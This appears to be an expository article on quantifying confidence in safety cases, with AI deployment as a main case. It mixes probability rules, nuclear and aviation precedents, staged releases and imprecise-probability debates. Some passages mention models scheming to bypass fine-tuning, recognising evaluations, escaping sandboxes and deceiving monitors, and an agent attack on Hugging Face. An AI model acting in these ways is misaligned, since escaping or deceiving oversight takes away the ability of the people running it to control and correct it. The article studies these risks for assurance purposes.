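To supply the probabilities, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and assigned them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to instances whose answers had stayed stable.

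They first tried the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the site's human forecasters and better calibrated, meaning they came closer to how often the events happened. Good calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster who can't tell likely events from unlikely ones can still be perfectly calibrated by giving every question the same probability, if that probability matches the share of events that happen.

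To compute credible intervals for these forecasts, Barrett and colleagues also assumed that each estimate carried the weight of ten observations. With a uniform prior, an estimate of 70% then has a 95% interval from 39% to 89%. With 100 observations, the interval would have been 60% to 78%. The panel's answers don't determine which number of observations is right.

The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters of the cybersecurity template was to prove justified. Seven estimates lay between 62% and 73%, including 71% for cyber risks outpacing the monitoring, 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a system down, and 69% for serious attacks staying undisclosed. The eighth defeater, that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning, received 19%. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the standard deviation of the estimates for each defeater was between four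 and seven percentage points.

This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the estimates are accurate. All 50 panellists came from one model with one set of training data, so they could all make the same mistake. The Metaculus questions had known answers, whereas we may never learn whether an attack went undisclosed.

If the estimates are roughly right, the template needs a lot of work. The most probable defeater, that attackers could use their own datasets to undermine the evaluation, has a probability of 73%. The chance that none of the eight defeaters is justified is therefore at most 27%, however they are related, and about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these doubts before using such a safety case.

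### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

The seven-day argument has seven parts that need a probability: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim about delay. The assessor's confidence levels in these parts are *p*₁ to *p*₇, and Assurance 2.0 has two rules for combining them.

1. If all seven parts are true, the seven-day claim is true. Confidence in the claim is therefore at least the probability that all seven are true.
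2. The product rule assumes that the parts are independent. The probability that all are true is then *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇.
3. The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the opposite case, in which at least one part is false. The doubt about each part is one minus the confidence in it.
4. Adding the seven doubts counts every situation in which a part is false. Situations in which several parts are false count more than once. The probability that at least one part is false therefore can't exceed the sum.
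5. The probability that all seven are true is then at least 1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*₇)]. If this is negative, the lower bound is zero.

The sum is exact when no two parts can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but with two independent doubts of 10% each, the chance that at least one is justified is 19%, not 20%, because both are justified 1% of the time. The lower bound holds for any relationship between the parts, which makes it more useful than they suggest. They list independence among its assumptions, but step 4 doesn't use it.

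For illustration, they gave the three pieces of evidence confidences of 60%, 90% and 80%. The product rule then gives an overall confidence of 43%, and the sum of doubts gives 30%. Including the four side-claims lowers these results to 20% and zero.

They then asked how much confidence each part would need, if all parts had the same confidence, to give 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, each of the seven parts can have a doubt of 0.714%, a seventh of the total 5%, so each needs 99.286% confidence. Under the product rule, each part needs the seventh root of 0.95, which is 99.270%. Both round to 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to reach for predictions about how people and organisations will behave.

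The two answers are close because small doubts rarely coincide if they are independent, so counting the overlap twice makes little difference. An assessor with enough evidence for 99.3% confidence in each part therefore gains almost nothing by assuming independence, and can use the guaranteed bound instead.

Longer arguments need more confidence in each part. For an argument with 100 parts, the sum-of-doubts rule requires 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. If confidence in each part is 99%, the rule gives a lower bound of zero, and multiplying the confidences gives 37%. According to Barrett and colleagues, the developers of Assurance 2.0 accept that the absolute figures mean little for large arguments and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak points.

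Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, most of whom were also sceptical of quantitative confidence methods. Thirteen had a negative view and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that anyone could turn a qualitative judgement into a reliable number.

Both rules also lower the result when an author adds a side-claim with any doubt, even if the argument already relied on the same assumption without stating it. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure by hand to reward a more thorough argument, but Barrett and colleagues find these adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Comparing two safety cases therefore requires checking that both state their assumptions in similar detail.

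Verbal grades need numbers before either rule can combine them. If "likely" means 80%, three claims can each be likely while the guaranteed confidence that all three are true is only 40%.

### When nobody knows how the claims are related

Suppose now that the assessor can say only that confidence in each of the seven parts is between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence in all seven together is lowest if every part is at 95% and no two doubts overlap, and highest if every part is at 99.9% and all the doubts coincide.

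| Relationship between the parts | Every part at 95% | Every part at 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No two can be false together | 65% | 99.3% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 99.3% |
| All true or all false together | 95% | 99.9% |

The bounds are therefore 65% and 99.9%, and both are possible. The lower one would occur if, in 100 equally likely situations, each part were false in five and no two parts were false in the same situation. At least one part would then be false in 35 of them. No rule can guarantee more than 65% without further information about the parts.

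Assuming independence would only narrow the range to between 69.8% and 99.3%. Most of its width comes from the assessor's uncertainty about the individual parts, so better evidence about the weakest parts would help more than studying how the parts are related.

Barrett and colleagues give reasons to expect some dependence. The same budget and staff may support the monitoring, the safety case and the shutdown procedure. If poor management would damage all three, the doubts overlap and the product rule is too pessimistic. But the product rule is too optimistic if the budget is fixed and spending on one activity takes money from another, because success in one then makes failure in another more likely. In that case, only 1 minus the sum of the doubts is still a safe lower bound on confidence.

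Assessors who know more about how the claims are related can ask experts for conditional probabilities. The experts estimate their confidence in the first claim, then in the second assuming that the first is true, and so on. These figures can always be multiplied, even if the claims are not independent. A Bayesian network records such relationships for a whole argument. Barrett and colleagues see Bayesian networks as a possible improvement, along with Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to sets of claims. Both require more judgements from the experts, who may find conditional probabilities harder to estimate.

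The upper bound of 99.9% applies only to the statement that all seven parts are true. The seven-day claim could be true even if one of them is false. For example, if detection takes two days instead of one, updating the safety case takes three and the shutdown takes one, the developer still finishes in six. Confidence in the seven-day claim therefore lies between 65% and 100%. Barrett and colleagues treat the parts as necessary as well as sufficient, which turns a lower bound on the claim into an estimate of it.

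For the same reason, 35% doubt about an argument does not mean a 35% chance of harm. The system may be harmless even if the argument is wrong.

Neither rule accounts for a forgotten claim, so if the developer overlooks a route to harm, the sum omits that route's probability. Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient is meant to cover this gap, but the doubt about that claim is especially hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had the same difficulty with monitoring for novel attacks. Under Assurance 2.0, developers should assess the risk from any doubt they leave unresolved, but they can't do this convincingly for an attack nobody has imagined.

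### Several arguments for one claim

The argument needs all seven parts to hold, so each extra part adds doubt. Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce doubt, provided that each would be enough on its own. Suppose an assessor has two such arguments and is between 80% and 95% confident that each is sound. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is sound is between 96% and 99.75%, which narrows the range from 15 percentage points to less than four.

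If the assessor doesn't know how the arguments are related, the bounds on confidence are 80% and 100%. The lower bound is no higher than for a single argument, because both arguments might fail for the same reason. A second argument therefore raises the lower bound only if the assessor can show that its weaknesses are at least partly different from those of the first.

When several arguments depend on the same assumption, the probability that at least one is sound can't exceed the probability that the assumption is true. Suppose two arguments each deserve 90% confidence and are independent except for a shared assumption that has a 95% chance of being true. The probability that at least one is sound is then 94.7%, compared with 99% if they were fully independent. Adding eight more arguments of the same kind would only raise it to just under 95%.

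Assurance 2.0 applies similar reasoning to evidence. A second piece of evidence adds most when, given the first, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose confidence in a claim is 80% after one test, and a second test has a 95% chance of a good result if the claim is true. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first, it may be just as likely to give a good result when the claim is false, in which case confidence stays at 80%. If it would give a good result only 20% of the time when the claim is false, that result raises confidence to 95%. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining intelligence from dark-web chat groups with reports from companies' security teams. The second source helps to the extent that it reveals attacks the first one misses.

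Anthropic's claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely has this structure, with four lines of argument supporting it. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and an examination of the current models' training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The overall grade is therefore stronger than the grade from any single line of argument.

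This can be correct if the lines provide separate evidence. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each line alone would reduce the probability of misalignment to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Four independent lines together reduce the odds to 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%. If all four reflect the same underlying evidence, the probability is still 20%.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If they do, the alignment assessment is less reliable, and so is the good record of earlier models, to the extent that it came from similar evaluations. Knowledge of how the training worked might not be affected by this problem, which makes it valuable even though Anthropic gives it one of the weaker grades.

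The protection that several safeguards give together also depends on whether they fail independently. OpenAI groups its protections into four layers, so that others can prevent or limit harm when one fails. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing to stop a dangerous action, and the failures were independent, all four would fail on average once in 10,000 such actions. If the failures were not independent, the chance of all four failing could be as high as 10%. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI learned from the attack that it should not rely on sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment, to contain highly capable models. A model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at deceiving a monitor, so the two safeguards may not fail independently.

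Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar view of diverse backup systems in general. They have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but find it very difficult to quantify the improvement or to show that there is one in a particular case. They conclude that diversity probably adds more to safety than to confidence in safety.

### Risk models, and guarantees for the worst events

Barrett and colleagues report that the developers of Assurance 2.0 recommend putting any claimed probability of harm inside the argument and justifying it there. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe how to produce such a number. Analysts write out scenarios that lead step by step from a source of danger to harm. They then estimate each scenario's likelihood and severity, accounting for how its steps depend on each other.

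Touzet and colleagues find that most AI work does only part of this. Developers measure what a model can do, but a capability score is an input to a risk model, not a measure of harm. It doesn't cover, for example, who would attack or which targets they would choose. Public estimates also tend to omit dependence between events. Touzet and colleagues propose several established methods for handling it, including Bayesian networks and copulas (functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together).

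Touzet and colleagues also argue that safety cases can't replace risk models, because safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or estimate each one's probability and severity. Feakins and colleagues would dispute this description. They say that in established safety engineering, engineers first search systematically for hazards and assess their risks, then present the results in the safety case. The disagreement is mostly about what to call the work, since Touzet and colleagues also want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases.

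In one arrangement they outline, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on signatories to model systemic risks.

Numerical estimates are not always feasible. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register as an example of a compromise, in which officials use a standard scoring system to place each threat in a category of likelihood and a category of impact. An AI developer could similarly define its verbal grades by stating which range of probabilities counts as "very low".

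Language models are difficult to analyze this way. The *Reactor Safety Study* could estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves and combine them in fault trees. Touzet and colleagues point out that a language model has no comparable parts that people designed and can interpret one by one. Training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data, and even the developers cannot fully explain how the resulting model works.

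Touzet and colleagues therefore also want deterministic guarantees, which rule out a specified event under stated conditions without assigning it a probability. They compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors, and found that all five combine guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks. In civil aviation, for example, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Since today's AI models are too opaque for strong deterministic guarantees, Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that developers can prove safe.

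Bloomfield and Rushby suggest instead putting a guard around the model, a separate, simpler component that checks each action and blocks unsafe ones. Engineers can sometimes verify the guard even if they can't explain the model, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. OpenAI has built barriers outside its models, including virtual machines and network controls that cut training systems off from the internet. It tests them by having its strongest models try to escape, which gives evidence, but not proof, that the barriers work.

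A proof would still depend on its assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. Engineers have traced the accidents to the requirements, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where nobody had dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A guard for an AI model could likewise work as specified and let through a dangerous action that its designers had not considered. In a seven-part argument with 1% doubt about each part, proving three parts would raise the guaranteed confidence only from 93% to 96%.

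## Can a deployment decision be made on an interval?

A regulator can compare the interval with a risk threshold. If the whole interval lies below the threshold, every admissible prior supports accepting the system, and if it lies above, every admissible prior supports rejecting it, so the regulator doesn't have to choose a prior in either case. The decision is hard when the interval straddles the threshold, because some admissible priors support acceptance and others support rejection.

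Suppose a company wants an autonomous machine to carry out 10,000 tasks and judges that the benefit outweighs the harm if the expected number of accidents is below 0.5, or 1 in 20,000 per task. The assessor is 80% confident that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per task, and can't justify any other belief. The machine has completed 1,000 representative tasks without an accident. The worst-case method described earlier then gives an interval of 0 to 0.94 expected accidents in the next 10,000 tasks, which includes values on both sides of the threshold.

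Three common rules for this case give different answers.

- Judge by the worst case. Since 0.94 is above 0.5, the company keeps the machine out of service.
- Weigh the best and worst cases. With equal weights the result is 0.47, so the company deploys the machine.
- Gather more evidence. About 1,100 more tasks without an accident would lower the worst case to 0.5, so the company continues testing.

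The worst-case rule picks the action whose lowest expected value across a set of priors is highest. Decision theorists call it gamma-maximin, after the usual symbol for that set. Salako and Muhammad describe conservative Bayesian inference as a special case with two actions, accept and reject. The value of accepting is the unknown probability that the software handles its future demands correctly, and the value of rejecting is the smallest such probability the assessor would tolerate.

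The worst-case rule can favour deployment. If people would otherwise do the 10,000 tasks and cause between 0.3 and 1.2 accidents, the worst case is worse without the machine than with it. An assessor who applies the rule only to the new system treats the old one's risk as if it were known.

The weighing rule, usually named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, requires the company to choose how much weight to give the worst case, and no test can determine that weight. In this example, the company deploys the machine if it gives the worst case less than about 53% of the weight. The best case is also hard to take seriously, because it comes from a prior that puts 80% of the probability on a machine that never has an accident and 20% on one that has an accident in every task. The first clean task rules out the second machine. When the best case is zero, as it often is after a clean test, the rule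 only multiplies the worst case by a fraction that the company chooses.

Of the three, only gathering evidence can narrow the interval, but it delays the benefit and may never settle the question, because the worst case can't fall below the assessor's stated bound, here 1 in 100,000. If the benefit were worth only a twentieth of an accident, the threshold would be 1 in 200,000, and no number of clean tasks would bring the worst case below it. The assessor would need to justify another belief instead.

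### Expected harm depends only on the mean

When harm is proportional to the number of failures, there is a good argument for using a single number. A system with pfd *q* fails *tq* times on average in *t* uses. If *q* is uncertain and has mean *q*\*, the expected number of failures is *tq*\*, regardless of the distribution's other features.

One system might have a known probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, while another has a 99% chance of a pfd of zero and a 1% chance of a pfd of 1 in 100. Both have an expected total of 100 failures in a million uses. Someone who cares only about expected total harm should be indifferent between them, although the second system's pfd is far less certain. Once they know the mean pfd, a credible interval adds nothing to their decision.

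But the mean depends on the prior, and the expected-harm argument doesn't establish which prior to use. After the 10,000 clean runs of the language model discussed earlier, the expected number of harmful outputs in 100 million uses was 100 under one prior and 10,000 under another. The machine's interval from 0 to 0.94 is also a range of means. An assessor who fully accepts the argument may still have to report that range.

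The mean is often most sensitive to the part of the prior with the least evidence behind it. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% have a probability of 1 in 100. A passenger on a newly certified model accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the worse 10%. If the share of bad models were 5%, the risk would halve.

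In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini favour using a fallback claim to limit the risk if the main claim is wrong. If a developer is 99% confident that the accident probability is 1 in a billion and has no other belief about it, the risk could be as high as 1 in 100, as in the earlier calculation from prior belief alone. If the developer can also show that the accident probability is no worse than 1 in 1,000 when the main claim is wrong, the upper bound falls to about 1 in 100,000.

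### A worse average with a better chance of survival

Harm isn't always proportional to the number of failures. A reactor operator or an airline may need to avoid even one serious failure in the system's lifetime, and after the first one the system leaves service or engineers redesign it. The relevant quantity is then the probability of completing all *t* uses without a serious failure.

Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, proved that if the mean pfd is *q*\*, then

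(1 − *q*\*)ᵗ ≤ probability of surviving *t* uses ≤ 1 − *q*\*.

The lower bound applies when the pfd is certain to equal its mean. The upper bound applies when the system always fails with probability *q*\* and otherwise never fails. For a fixed mean, uncertainty about the pfd can therefore only raise the chance of survival or leave it unchanged, because it concentrates the expected failures in the bad systems. A system that fails a thousand times adds a thousand failures to the average but counts as only one system that didn't survive.

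Ranking systems by their chance of surviving without failure can give the opposite order to ranking them by mean probability of failure on demand (pfd). Strigini and Wright compare a system whose pfd is almost certainly 1 in 10,000 with one that has a 1% chance of always failing and otherwise never fails. Over 1,000 demands, the first has a 90.5% chance of surviving without failure and the second has a 99% chance. If use continued after each failure, the expected number of failures would be 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second. The system with the lower mean pfd is guaranteed to have the better chance of survival only while the number of demands is below roughly the ratio of the two means, which here is 100.

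The result also gives a quick safe estimate when the mean is known only to lie in an interval. Every admissible prior for the autonomous machine has a mean accident probability of at most 0.94 in 10,000, so the chance of completing 10,000 tasks without an accident is at least 39%. This estimate can be far too pessimistic. A separate calculation shows that the lowest chance under any admissible prior is actually 77%.

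It also means that a wider distribution isn't automatically more cautious. Strigini and Wright describe a regulator and a developer who agree on a mean pfd, after which the regulator, to be cautious, insists on wide confidence limits around it. The wider limits raise the predicted chance of survival, which makes the forecast more optimistic. They found the same mistake in the parameter-estimation handbook that Atwood and others wrote for the NRC, which describes a larger variance as conservative. This effect depends on the mean staying fixed, and an assessor who becomes less certain because of a newly suspected fault will usually have to raise the mean too.

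Many decision-makers would resist a broad distribution even when it gives a better chance of survival. Strigini and Wright consider a system that meets its accident target but has a 1% chance of being 50 times worse than the target. That possibility contributes only half of the permitted risk. They expect that regulators would often refuse such a system anyway, partly because an accident would reveal that they had approved a very dangerous one. They leave open whether society wants its regulators to act on this kind of regret. They also point out that realistic testing, where it is cheap, can reduce both the uncertainty and the risk.

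### What regulators do with a straddling result

The NRC's standard practice is to compare a mean with a threshold. Its 2009 guidance, which Strigini and Wright quote, specifies the mean for most regulatory applications. The analyst assigns a distribution to each uncertain input, such as a pump's failure rate, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these distributions to find the mean core-damage frequency. The revised guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), sometimes allows a point estimate with an uncertainty interval in the simplest of its three categories of analysis.

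An analyst can't always get the right mean by putting the mean of each input into the formula. Suppose two pumps of the same design back each other up. There is a 90% chance that the design is perfect and a 10% chance that it gives each pump a pfd of 1 in 100, so the mean pfd is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two means gives a 1 in a million chance that both pumps fail, but the correct figure is 1 in 100,000 because a bad design affects both. Drouin and colleagues warn that ignoring this shared uncertainty makes the mean too low. Strigini and Wright's guarantee doesn't generally extend to such backup systems either.

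The NRC doesn't decide on the mean alone. Drouin and colleagues allow for results that meet, challenge or exceed the guidelines. According to an NRC training course, the decision-maker should find out whether uncertainties could challenge the guideline, and whether the applicant can identify and remedy their main cause. The applicant can refine the analysis, change the request, or add monitoring or other compensating measures. This resembles the rule of gathering more evidence, but it starts from the mean under the analyst's chosen priors. If that mean is well below the guideline, people might never try a different prior.

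At Sizewell B, where the estimates of the software's probability of failure on demand straddled the required threshold, the British regulators relaxed the requirement from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Hypothetical defensible estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 would straddle the original threshold but meet the new one. Relaxing the requirement works only if another part of the plant can compensate for the weaker software requirement, as the hardware backup did at Sizewell.

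A study group on computer systems in nuclear plants later recommended that the regulators formally recognise how much confidence a risk assessment deserves. British safety law already uses the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues recount that members of the group suggested a counterpart for confidence, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", but nobody had adopted it by the time of their 2011 paper. The principles that the regulator reissued in 2006 don't state a required level of confidence, but they require independent checks of the finished software and of its test programme. If the checks find weaknesses in how the software was produced, the developers have to compensate for them.

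Civil aviation has a stricter threshold but relies less on numbers to show that a design meets it. The rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one over the combined service life of all aircraft of a type, which engineers translate into about 1 in a billion per flight hour. No feasible test could establish a rate that low in advance. Western regulators therefore accept evidence that developers of software and other complex designs followed demanding practices, and they monitor aircraft in service.

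### One clean year and the next five

Staged deployment replaces one large decision with several smaller ones. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how far each stage may go, using self-driving vehicles as their example. The developer starts with a small fleet and extends its use only as far as the worst-case chance of a mishap stays within an agreed limit.

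The calculation extends Strigini and Povyakalo's formula for the car maker's second year. *P* is again the prior probability of no faults, and *s* is the chance that a faulty vehicle type would have produced the fleet's clean record. If the next stage is *k* times as long as that record, the chance of completing it without a mishap is

[*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*s*].

The assessor uses the value of *s* that makes this chance lowest. The "confidence horizon" is the clean record multiplied by the largest *k* that still gives the required confidence. The table gives the prior belief *P* needed for different values of *k*.

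| Next stage as a multiple of the clean record | *P* needed for 90% confidence | *P* needed for 95% | *P* needed for 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

An assessor with *P* = 92% who requires 95% confidence can therefore use one clean year to support five more years with the same fleet. If *P* is 50%, one clean year supports only about ten more weeks.

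The calendar time is shorter if the fleet is growing, because the fleet drives more each month. For a fleet that adds the same number of vehicles each month from the start, the horizon is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the elapsed time. With *k* = 5, one clean year supports about 1.45 more years. A sudden expansion has a larger effect. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months in a restricted environment, which would support another ten years at that fleet size. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon at 15.4 months or more.

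For vehicles on public roads, a belief that there are no faults is hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues instead consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in each stage. This gives *k* = 3, as long as the total distance is too short for that small accident rate to matter. If there are no accidents, one vehicle may run for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. The fleet then has a record of 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 4.3 months for the nine vehicles.

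There is no record before the first month, so in the worst case the chance of a mishap that month is about 20%, which is all of the assessor's initial doubt. This doesn't meet the 90% requirement. The developer has to accept this risk for one vehicle or reduce the doubt another way, such as by testing on a closed track.

If a vehicle has a fault that will eventually cause an accident, deploying in stages means the accident will probably happen while few vehicles are in use. The developer can then withdraw them and fix the fault. Staging doesn't make the faulty vehicle safer or prevent that first accident.

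### When the first failure is the catastrophe

This advantage disappears if one failure can do unlimited harm. A small first stage gives a catastrophe fewer chances to happen but does not limit its size, and nobody can learn from the first one. The acceptable probability per stage is far below the 5% or 10% in the vehicle examples, so the formula allows very little expansion. With *P* = 90% and a limit of 1 in a million per stage, a year without failures justifies only about 13 more minutes of use at the same scale. To justify another full year, the assessor would need an initial doubt of no more than about 4 in a million.

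Assessors can learn sooner by counting near misses as mishaps. Bishop and colleagues allow for this in both papers, for example by treating any violation of a vehicle's safety limits as a potential accident. Counting near misses helps only with catastrophes that have detectable precursors, because a system that goes directly from normal operation to disaster would have a clean record until then.

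The record also has to come from the same system, used in the same way. A retrained component or a new environment can change the failure rate, which is why Zhao and colleagues required more miles after a software update. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites several extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that make it possible to use earlier evidence after such a change.

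Evidence from the old setting can raise confidence only so far. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), the assessor has 80% prior confidence in the vehicle and 90% confidence that it will be no worse in its new setting. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, worst-case confidence is 84.4% without any earlier record. Adding a record of 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 89.9%, where it levels off. To raise it further, the assessor needs more evidence from the new setting or a better reason to think that the two settings are alike.

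### What an AI risk threshold would have to specify

All of these methods need a numerical threshold with a unit, so none can use "very low" or "no unacceptable risk". The unit matters because it can greatly change what the same number requires. If a system is used 100 million times a year, a limit of 1 in a million per use allows an expected 100 failures a year, while a limit of 1 in a million per year requires a probability of failure per use of about 1 in 100 trillion.

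Whoever sets the threshold must also state which quantity it limits. Strigini and Wright point out that a requirement for a probability of failure on demand of at most 1 in 100,000 could refer to the mean, or to a minimum confidence that the true value is no higher. The mean suits harms that add up, such as individual pieces of bad medical advice. For an event that must not happen even once, such as a model helping someone to release a pathogen, the limit should be on the chance that it happens at all during the whole deployment.

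Before testing begins, whoever sets the threshold should decide which priors are admissible and what happens if the threshold falls inside the interval. Otherwise a developer can choose whichever rule leads to approval after seeing the results. For example, the 80% belief about the autonomous machine supports deployment if the company weighs the best and worst cases equally, but not if it uses the worst case alone.

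A staged release needs a count of uses, a limit on the next stage, a definition of the failure that would stop the release, and a rule for how much of the model's record carries over to a new version. The developer must also be able to end the stage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after the first serious failure, but one that has published the model's weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

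## Is one carefully judged number better than a range?

Many Bayesian statisticians would object to the interval before anyone tries to base a decision on it. They think a careful assessor weighs everything she knows and arrives at one probability for each event. Dennis Lindley, one of the best-known defenders of this view, based it on coherence, which Apostolakis and Mosleh had also invoked for their core-melt estimate.

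In a common form of the argument, an assessor gives one number for "the system will fail this year" and another for "it won't". Her penalty for each is the squared distance between her number and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. If she gives 0.3 and 0.6, her total penalty is 0.85 if the system fails and 0.25 if it doesn't. With 0.35 and 0.65, it would be 0.845 or 0.245, which is lower either way. For any two numbers that don't add up to 1, there are two that do and that have a lower total penalty whether or not the system fails. Similar arguments lead to the other rules of probability.

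This shows that single numbers have to obey the rules of probability. The scoring scheme accepts only single numbers, so it can't show that the assessor has to give them. Suppose she trades tickets that pay $1 if the system fails. She might buy at 10 cents or less, sell at 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. If those prices are the lowest and highest probabilities in a set of priors, no combination of these trades can guarantee her a loss. The philosopher Seamus Bradley criticises both the betting and the accuracy arguments for precise probabilities, and prefers sets of probabilities as a model of uncertain belief.

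A defender of single numbers can answer that a regulator must either license the system or refuse, and that the choice reveals a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a way to tell indecision from a tie, which is to add a small bonus to one option. The bonus would break an exact tie, but a regulator who can't decide about a machine that might cause between 0 and 0.94 accidents would still be undecided if the licence fee rose by a pound.

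### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tried to show that a range leads to bad decisions. He imagines an agent who cares only about money and whose probability for some claim H, such as rain tomorrow, is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers her two bets in a row, and she knows in advance that both are coming. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

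| Probability of H | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 45% | $3.75 | $1.25 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | $10.00 | $5 |

Anyone with a single probability takes at least one bet, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. For the agent with the range, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. Under many rules for imprecise probabilities, she may refuse A, then refuse B, and pass up a guaranteed $5. Elga considers that plainly irrational.

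Elga also rejects the obvious repairs. The agent could bet as if her probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then she would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and anyone who finds a precise probability unjustified should find that price unjustified too. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to between 60% and 80%, so that she accepts B. But by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain without learning anything about the weather. She could instead plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not she was first offered A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

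The argument does not defeat the worst-case rule from the previous section, as Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but the agent has to look ahead. If she has accepted A, adding B turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5, so she will accept B. If she has refused A, the worst case for B is an expected loss of $7.50, so she will refuse it and end up with nothing. Knowing this, she accepts A and then B. An agent who applied the rule to each bet separately would refuse both.

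*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies more broadly that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Elga's bets do show a practical risk in judging related decisions separately. A regulator might consider a deployment at one meeting and, at another, an emergency response plan that helps only if the deployment goes badly. If she judges each by its worst case, she could reject both, even if the two together would be beneficial under every admissible prior.

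Even if Elga is right, a safety case can still use bounds. He argues that each rational person has a precise probability, but he allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different ones. A developer could therefore report the lowest and highest results that reasonable assessors would reach, without claiming that any assessor's own probability is an interval. This is the sensitivity-analysis interpretation that Pericchi described.

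### The same 50% from different evidence

Peter Walley argued for ranges on the grounds that when evidence is scarce, beliefs should be indeterminate and the probability model should be imprecise. He called this lack of information "the most important source of imprecision". An assessor who gives a precise number in such a case claims knowledge they don't have. For the language model with 10,000 clean runs, the uniform and Jeffreys priors gave expected failure rates that differed by a factor of two. Reporting only one of these rates implies that there is a reason to prefer it, but the test didn't provide one.

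A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of two coins, one that has landed heads about half the time in 100 tosses and one that has never been tossed. An assessor who gives a single number for each will probably say 50% for heads on the next toss of both, even though there is much more evidence about the first coin.

Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference between the coins appears as soon as new evidence arrives. Under the uniform prior, one more head raises the chance for the well-tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, while one head raises it for the untested coin from 50% to 67%. A full distribution for each coin's bias therefore shows how much evidence supports the 50%. This is a good reply, but the untested coin's new figure again depends on the prior. It would be 75% under the Jeffreys prior, while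 the tested coin's would still be 50.5%.

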